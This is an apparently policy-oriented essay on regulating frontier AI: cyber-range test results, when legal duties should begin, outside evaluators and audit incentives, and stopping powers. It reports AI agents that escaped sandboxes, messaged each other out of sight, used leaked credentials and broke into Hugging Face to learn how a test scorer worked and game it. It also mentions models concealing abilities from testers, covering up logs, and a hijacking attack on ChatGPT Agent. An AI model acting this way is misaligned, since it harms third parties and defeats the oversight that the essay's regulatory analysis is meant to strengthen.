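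The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, whereas two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all of their completed runs. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI's caveats suggest that the test may have overstated the danger in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and no people or AI systems responded to the attack. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the test may have understated the danger in other ways, because AISI says that larger budgets, better software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

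The two newer models always succeeded where the older one always failed, and the caveats do not easily explain that difference. The test is therefore good evidence of a large increase in ability. The caveats still make it hard to say what would happen on a real network, and the test does not show how many real companies the models could break into.

Some evidence also comes from real systems. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own computer systems, and every model found problems worth fixing.

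Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the December result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and he urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. That advice would be worth following even if the danger is smaller than it appeared in the test.

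### What a regulator can decide from test results

A genuine success on a test shows that a model can do the task, at least under the test's conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, used poor tools or missed an attempt by the model to hide what it could do. Test results are therefore better evidence for restricting a model than for declaring it safe.

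| Decision | Can test results support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a developer's claim that its model cannot do something dangerous | Yes | One success is enough, once someone has ruled out cheating |
| Require stronger safeguards or limit who can use the model | Yes | A demonstrated ability is a good reason for precautions, even if the chance of harm is uncertain |
| Warn likely victims and tell them to prepare | Yes | Preparation is useful even if the test overstates the danger |
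| Accept that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Only for the version, tools and budget tested, with a safety margin | The testers may not have brought out everything the model can do |
| Find that residual risk is below a numerical limit | Not on their own | The answer also depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves |
| Approve a model for all uses, with no end date | No | Users will try things the testers did not, and the model and its tools will change |

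Even the decisions in the first rows take time. METR says that evaluating a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review suspected cheating. If a law gave the regulator three days to object, the regulator would have only scores that nobody had checked.

If a law uses tests to approve models, each approval should state the model version, the tools and the amount of computing power that the testers used, and should lapse when any of these changes substantially. Developers update their models often, so the law would also have to say which changes are large enough to require new tests.

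Test results are hardest for a regulator to handle when they neither demonstrate a danger nor rule it out. Several companies got such results for biological weapons in 2025 and chose to add safeguards. A law could require the same response, but later evidence would sometimes make the precautions look unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections partly because its own trials found that the model gave novices notable help in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues gave novices the same model without its safety filters, along with several others, and found no significant improvement in the novices' laboratory performance. Their trial was too small to show that Anthropic had been wrong, and Anthropic had to decide before the trial began.

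## Should duties begin before training, internal use or public release?

A finished model is already running on the developer's computers by the time testers can examine it. A law's duties could begin earlier, because "before deployment" might mean any of five moments.

| Moment | What the developer knows | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The planned compute and data, how earlier models behaved, how secure its own systems are | Every harm from the new model, since it does not exist yet |
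| During the run | How abilities and bad habits are developing, from tests on partly trained versions | Further training of a dangerous model, and harm by agents that act during training |
| Before internal use | Results of tests on the finished model | Damage to the company's own code and networks, and use of the model to build its successor |
| Before release to customers | Test results, plus experience from staff use | Misuse by the public (the developer can also withdraw the model later) |
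| Before publishing the weights | All of this, plus reports of misuse by customers | Permanent loss of control over who runs the model, and with which safeguards |

Under most laws in force, the main duties begin when a model is released. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing seriously harmed another company, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

### The Hugging Face incident

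In spring 2026, OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score on a task. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. One of them, an internal prototype, later drove the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The trouble began during training. In May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving messages for one another, and some got onto the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI records that a few even used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The company gives these dates for what followed:

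- Late May: an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- 5 July: after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
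- 8 July: agents reached the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 19 to 21 July: OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it to Hugging Face a day later, and told the public the day after that.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its full account.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test when they ran code on 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common goal in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer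 worked so that they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and the prototype for most of the rest.

OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning for dangerous plans during many of its training runs, but not during these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for. OpenAI also found that running the prototype with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But testers deliberately remove such protections to see everything a model can do, so tests of dangerous abilities need better containment than ordinary use does.

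The account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the events of May and June, and Greenblatt adds that the agreement also excluded assessing how effective OpenAI's safeguards and investigation were. The two groups took no payment and saw about 1,300 transcripts, so their findings on how the agents behaved that week are much better supported than anything published about why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

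Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic's agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Common Dreams includes Meta among the companies whose models broke through their developers' safeguards. These reports do not show how often such incidents happen, since companies largely choose what to disclose.

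### What the law required in July

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. It required OpenAI to publish and follow a safety framework that covered internal use of its models, and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from that use. Lawyers could dispute whether testing a prototype counts as "use". Even if it does, OpenAI did not have to show anyone that its sandbox was secure before training started, or before testing resumed on 7 July. The law's transparency report was never due because OpenAI did not release the prototype.

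The duty to report incidents would have come too late to help. It is doubtful whether the break-in met California's definition of a critical safety incident, and the warning signs before it were less likely to qualify. Even if the alert of 27 June had counted, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, until 12 July, and by then its agents were inside Hugging Face.

The EU's AI Act applies to models that a developer places on the market. On a plain reading, it does not cover a research prototype that nobody outside the company can use. In any case, the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

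A law whose duties started at "internal deployment" might have missed this incident, because OpenAI's staff were testing the prototype and had not yet put it to work. The earlier misbehaviour happened during training. For the law to cover both, its duties would have to apply explicitly to training runs and tests, at least those in which a model acts as an agent with tools.

### Proposals that reach inside the company

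OpenAI changed its own rules first. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI now also requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff had let the test continue. A legislature could make the new rule binding without predicting what any model will be able to do.

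In September OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. Such a safety case would have to argue that the company can contain both the model it is training and the one it may later sell. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers would need safeguards in place before crossing each threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

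Amodei's proposal of the same day ties duties to events instead of thresholds. A company would assess the risk each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and again before release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Officials could block any of these steps. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and smaller companies would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Infocom reports that Anthropic has begun assessing its own training and internal use in this way.

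He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control. A flaw that humans missed in one model could pass into the next before anyone had studied the first.

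### How much a wait would slow things down

Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days for models that advance the frontier. During the wait, it may still use a model for safety and security research once it has judged internal use safe. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time, and that he thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately being used to build its successor.

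A simple model shows what the difference could mean. Suppose the research for the next generation would take 180 days with the help of the old model, and that the new model makes the work *s* times as fast. If the company has to wait *w* days before it can use the new model, the research takes:

T = w + (180 − w) / s

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
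| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

At a speed-up of 1.5, the 14-day wait adds less than five days, while the 90-day wait adds a month. The present effect is probably closer to the top row than the bottom. The Straits Times reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But that figure covers all the AI help the company uses, much of which the old model would still supply during a wait.

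The waiting period matters more if AI becomes much better at research. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 rounds a year in which a new model helps build the next, although training time would reduce that number. A 60-day wait would allow about six rounds and a 90-day wait about four. The rule also has a loophole, because an older model that has finished its wait could become good enough to build the next generation without the newest one.

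Fourteen days is also a short time to examine a model. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a single evaluation could take up the whole wait. At OpenAI, more than six weeks passed between the first sign of trouble in late May and the break-in, and the leaders responsible for incident response still had not understood what the messages meant. Sixty to 90 days would give a slow organisation a better chance. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, considers even these periods "too fast" and says nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that the wait does not cap the pace of research, at least while older models can continue it.

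No waiting period would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it happened while the agents were taking a test, and the purpose of a waiting period is to allow time for testing. Containment and monitoring are more urgent for that kind of accident.

### Objections to starting before release

Regulators would have trouble checking what happens inside a company. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides which projects count as safety research and are therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The blogger still believes the company moved the run, because its October prospectus disclosed a delay to investors, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

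If a company had to notify a regulator of the date and planned compute of each large training run, penalties for false statements would discourage it from lying. The European Commission's guidelines already call for similar notice above the EU's compute threshold. Exemptions for safety research are harder to police, because a better method for supervising AI agents can make those agents both safer and more useful. An outside evaluator working inside the company could examine some of these projects, though disputes would remain.

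Mowshowitz also does not see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic if it chose to. This is a serious problem for open questions, such as whether a model's risk is acceptable, but less serious for facts that an inspector can check. For example, an inspector can find out whether monitors cover every test that involves tools, which they did not at OpenAI in July.

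The main argument for waiting until release is cost. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI companies to drug makers, which experiment freely in the laboratory but must pass strict safety tests before selling a product. On this view, AI research should continue at full speed, with strict tests before release. But OpenAI's agents left the laboratory during a routine test, which a drug cannot do on its own. The pathogen laboratories that Anderljung and colleagues used as a precedent are a closer comparison, because American law regulates the research itself.

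However, OpenAI said that its September pause on training and evaluating most of its capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard. A common rule would slow domestic rivals too, but not foreign ones, so Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. They would first define a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then push companies to move resources away from the riskiest work only if someone crosses it. They also want any measure taken now to have few drawbacks if the danger turns out to be small. Mandatory monitoring and secure sandboxes come closer to meeting that standard than a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days.

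Another objection is that before training there is no model to test. A regulator could not ask for a hacking score or a trial with novices. It could still ask the company to show:

- how it protects the weights and isolates its agents;
- which training and test runs its monitors will cover;
- what went wrong with the previous model, and what it has changed since;
- who can stop the run, and who must agree before it restarts;
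- at which points it will test partly trained versions, and which results would make it stop.

OpenAI could have answered all of these questions in April 2026. Honest answers would have revealed gaps, but not everything, because the agents also exploited software flaws that nobody knew about. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval might only give official endorsement to risky work, Common Dreams reports. Their argument is a strong objection to treating an assessment before training as proof that the model will be safe, but a much weaker objection to barring a company without working monitors from starting training.

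Tests during the run can catch some of what the first assessment misses. OpenAI found afterwards that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made it more likely in the later tests. Somebody monitoring those rates could have stopped the run and changed the tasks. Testing only the finished model would have revealed the behaviour after it was already established.

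### Publishing the weights

While a model runs only on servers the developer controls, the developer can correct a bad decision by blocking a user, adding a filter, restricting a dangerous feature or shutting the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options, and a recall order would bind the developer but not the people with copies. A law can therefore control the model itself only until the weights are published, so publication should require a separate decision even if the developer already sells access to the model.

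That decision also requires different evidence. A safety case for a chatbot can rely on monitoring and account bans, but a developer publishing weights has to assume that attackers will remove every safeguard. The developer would mainly have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, even after fine-tuning, or that publication adds little to what people can already get. The tests described in the previous section are weakest at showing that a model lacks an ability.

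A law could require developers to offer a powerful model through their own servers for some months before publishing its weights. Users would then have time to discover abilities that the testers missed, just as researchers learned how much step-by-step prompting helped GPT-3 only after its release. The delay would also postpone the benefits of open weights, which let independent researchers study a model closely and let small firms build on it without depending on a large company. Limiting the requirement to models with dangerous capabilities would mean it did not affect most open models.

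The time such a rule provides depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In August OpenAI expected many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach abilities comparable to those of its own agents "soon". The estimates of algorithmic progress in *The Closing Window* imply, very roughly, that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match today's best model in seven to 25 months. An open developer would do so faster if it had more compute or trained on a leading model's outputs. If the gap is near the bottom of that range, a rule that covers only the leading companies gives hospitals and software makers less than a year to prepare.

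Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, and it can happen as soon as the weights exist. A duty to protect them therefore has to apply before training starts. Anthropic gives stronger protection of its weights as one reason for moving its next training run to January. Mynavi News reports that the company now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

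## Who should check the developer's assessment?

Outsiders cannot see whether a developer carries out duties that begin before training or internal use, because those duties apply inside the company. The developer knows its model best, but it loses money if its own assessment comes out badly. Honest staff can also convince themselves of the answer they expected. OpenAI says it brings in outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation".

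Experts favoured outside checking well before this year's incidents. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 possible measures. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it. The sample came mostly from universities (41%) and non-profits (40%), with only 8% from industry. The survey also assumed competent regulatory oversight and good implementation, which are hard to achieve.

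### Testing, auditing and reviewing

An outside checker can test a model, audit a company's process or review a safety case, and each job calls for different access.

Testing a model means trying to make it do something dangerous. In 2025 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

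A tester needs the model with its tools, a version with the safeguards removed, and preferably the model's written reasoning. Britain's AISI received non-public versions with some safeguards removed for its biological tests. Testers rarely need their own copy of the weights, because they can run and fine-tune the model on the developer's machines.

Auditing a process means checking whether the company did what its framework or the law requires. The yearly audits in Illinois, which start in 2028, are mainly of this kind. The auditor needs test logs, incident records, dated versions of the framework and private conversations with staff, but may not need access to the model. Whether OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July counted as a failure would depend on what the company had promised in its framework.

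Reviewing a safety case means judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

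A reviewer needs the data behind each claim and people who can answer questions about it. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Reviews also take time. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, puts the review of the February report on 8 May and the two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Requiring a review like these before a release would delay it by two or three months unless the reviewer started earlier.

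### Protecting trade secrets

A checker may need the facts a company most wants to hide. For example, a new training method might explain why a model cheats and also be worth billions to a rival. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an October Reuters report carried by CNA, describes disputes and redactions over this kind of information.

Some simple precautions can protect sensitive information. The checker can work on the company's premises and laptops, so that sensitive files never leave. A contract can put a few categories of information off limits. The published report can omit details that the regulator sees, and can state whether the omissions affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with such a statement.

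A voluntary contract provides no one to settle disputes. If a company says that a paragraph would reveal a trade secret and the evaluator disagrees, the evaluator can complain in public but cannot publish the paragraph. A law could give the regulator the unredacted report and let it decide.

Giving outside evaluators access to models creates security risks. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside partners. An evaluator that handles models that lack safeguards therefore needs containment as good as the developer's, or must use the developer's.

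### Four possible checkers

| | Government institute | Licensed private auditor | Embedded evaluator | Self-certification with later inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the law compels; in Britain and America, whatever the developer agrees to | Set by law or contract; mostly records and staff | Potentially the widest, with daily contact with staff | Complete for the company; inspectors see what remains afterwards |
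| Expertise | Good on attackers, helped by secret intelligence | Good on records and controls; few firms can test frontier models | Learns one developer's systems in detail | Highest, since the staff built the model |
| Independence | Takes no fees from developers, but ministers can interfere | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Depends on who controls access and publication | None until an inspector arrives |
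| Cost | Taxpayers or a levy | Fees for each audit | A permanent team at each company | Lowest |
| Speed | Limited by staff numbers | Weeks or months | Quick, because the team is already there | Immediate |

A government institute is the natural choice to check assessments of biological weapon and cyberattack risks, because part of the evidence is secret, including intelligence on likely attackers. But the institute depends on the government of the day, which may not want strict checks.

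Licensing private auditors would let more people check developers' assessments without the government having to employ them all. Amodei suggests either an agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. California's SB 813 moves toward the private option by setting up state approval for auditors. AB 1405, a Californian bill from 2025, proposed a lighter scheme that would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct to it. The public could use the register to identify auditors, but enrolment would not show that an auditor can evaluate a frontier model.

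Self-certification is cheap, and it suits products whose faults a manufacturer can fix later. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* pointed out that in 2025 Anthropic alone judged whether it was complying with its voluntary policy. Anthropic could also change the policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before reaching the third, then released a model under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the promise and that its current policy did set thresholds for the fourth level.

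Later inspection could catch a broken promise if the records survive. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so inspectors may not be able to rely on logs that a model could have altered.

### When the audited company pays

A private auditor paid by the companies it checks has a reason to please them. Suppose an audit firm expects $25 million in future fees from one developer, and an unfavourable report carries a 40% chance of losing that client. An honest but unfavourable report then costs the firm $10 million on average. If a regulator rechecks one report in ten, and being caught in a false one costs the firm $50 million, a false report costs only $5 million on average. The regulator could make false reports cost more than honest ones by rechecking more than one in five. Or it could choose and pay the auditor itself, which removes the expected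 $10 million loss from an unfavourable report.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such a reform on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year. Working with the state regulator, the economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

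- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements, which the economists called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The economists took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors.

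Honest auditing under the new system also led plants to cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. This effect was modest compared with the change in the reports.

The findings on incentives should also apply to AI, since an evaluator who depends on a developer for next year's contract is in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat. Back-checks could work well for model tests, because a second team can rerun a sample of the tests months later if the developer has to keep the exact version that the evaluator examined.

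Other features of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organisations can evaluate them. Random assignment means little with three qualified evaluators, and frequent rotation would waste the months each one spends learning a developer's systems. The Gujarati auditors were measuring smoke and waste water against numerical limits, and could have reported the right numbers but often chose not to. An AI evaluator may be honest and still miss a dangerous ability, and two good reviewers may disagree about a safety case. The economists also introduced the reforms together, so it is unclear from their main comparison whether central payment would have worked without back-checks.

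One company that would have to contribute to central payment of evaluators supports the idea. Anthropic says that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. For now, Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator directly.

### Embedded evaluators so far

In September 2026 Amodei promised to put independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the terms, which included desks, badges, company laptops and permissions like those of the internal risk teams. The evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The voluntary White House accord that several AI companies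 signed later that month also calls for outside assessment.

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published a letter on what independence requires. They asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes.

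METR comes closer to meeting the letter's conditions. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although developers give it model access and free use. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill, because the developer can decline to renew its access unless a law requires it.

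The agreements differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
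| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet settled |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
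| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised. Six METR staff have office space and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Amodei and the company both compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But METR can only publish what it finds, without the regulatory powers that bank examiners can call on.

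OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's offer of "deep access", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers. But Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm a point, which gives readers some warning.

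Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he calls the access "nothing like employee level". The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The last gap is the most serious for a safety shield regime, because the July incident was partly a failure of process. In an earlier post, Mowshowitz also doubted Anthropic's commitment, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide and finds real openness expensive.

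In its announcement, OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, with longer placements to follow. The company says it wrote the rules with input from the evaluators to balance access with security and confidentiality. It says the industry does not yet have a standard for such work. In a footnote, it concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. This supports Mowshowitz's main complaint, though a limited pilot could still grow into what Altman promised.

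Staff also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A law could protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions through an approved channel.

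Access is of little use to outside assessors if they don't have enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. By contrast, METR staff have twice spent three weeks attacking a developer's monitoring systems, first at Anthropic and then, with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses both times.

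### Could a public body do the work?

The American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The British budget is therefore about $80 million. If a technical employee costs $400,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 people and $80 million for 200, with nothing left for computing.

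To roughly estimate the staff a regime would need, suppose the law covers eight developers that together produce 20 new models or major updates a year.

| Task | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded teams | Six people at each of eight developers | 48 |
| Model tests | Five people for four weeks on each of 20 models | 9 |
| Safety case reviews | Three people for three weeks, three times for each model | 12 |
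| Total | A working year of 45 weeks | 69 |

These 69 people would cost about $28 million a year, nearly three times what the American centre receives. The British institute has a large enough budget to cover them, but it already has research and testing to do. The estimate leaves out lawyers, back-checks and emergencies like the one in July.

Private funding for evaluation is already much larger than public funding. In six months, METR secured commitments of about $71 million, seven times the American centre's yearly allocation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If the government does not pay for its own experts, its knowledge of frontier models will come mostly from organisations that developers have chosen.

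The regulator could employ only some of the 69 people and hire outside evaluators for the rest of the work, paying them from a central fund and setting their access by law. Its own staff would repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests and handle anything secret. New York's RAISE Act already makes large developers share the cost of the office that runs it. If eight developers split $28 million, each would pay $3.5 million, or 0.7% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold.

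Hiring may be harder than raising the money, because developers want the same people. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

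## Who should be able to stop a model, and on what evidence?

An evaluator who finds a danger can only report it, and somebody else has to decide whether the model goes ahead. A law that gives someone the power to stop a model has to settle what that person must prove and what happens to the model in the meantime.

Rules on proof matter most when the evidence is inconclusive, as test results for frontier models often are. The burden of proof then determines who loses. Suppose tests cannot show whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. The developer can release the model if the government has to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe. The standard of proof separately sets how strong the evidence must be, from reasonable suspicion to near certainty.

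### Who has to prove what

The table compares five kinds of stopping power, with American examples from other fields.

| Power | Who has to prove what | If nobody decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased | New drugs and new aircraft designs |
| Notice with a waiting period | The developer supplies evidence and waits; the agency needs some other power to stop it | The developer can release when the wait ends | Large mergers, which usually wait 30 days while officials decide whether to sue |
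| Release unless an agency objects | The agency must give reasons, which the developer can then contest | The developer can release | First trials of a drug in people, which can start after 30 days unless the regulator imposes a hold |
| Court order | The agency must persuade a judge | The model stays in use | Injunctions against polluting factories |
| Emergency order after an incident | The agency points to something that has happened and acts at once; the argument comes later | The model stays in use | The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 |

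An understaffed agency will often fail to decide in time. Its backlog delays every developer under prior approval, including the careful ones, but lets models through under the other four powers.

A law also has to say what the standard of proof applies to. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A judge who asks whether a disaster is more likely than not will let the model go ahead, although few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. It would be better to ask whether it is more likely than not that the risk exceeds a stated limit, such as 0.1%.

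### What prior approval needs

In his June essay, Amodei took aircraft regulation as his model. Before an American manufacturer can sell a new airliner, it has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets published standards. One standard requires any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean about once in a billion flight hours.

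Engineers calculate this from the failure rates of parts, because checking it by flying a new aircraft would take billions of hours. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The method requires that the failure rates are known and that the systems are independent. Neither condition holds for AI developers. They may put several filters around a model, but one well-designed jailbreak could defeat them all, so multiplying the failure rates would understate the risk.

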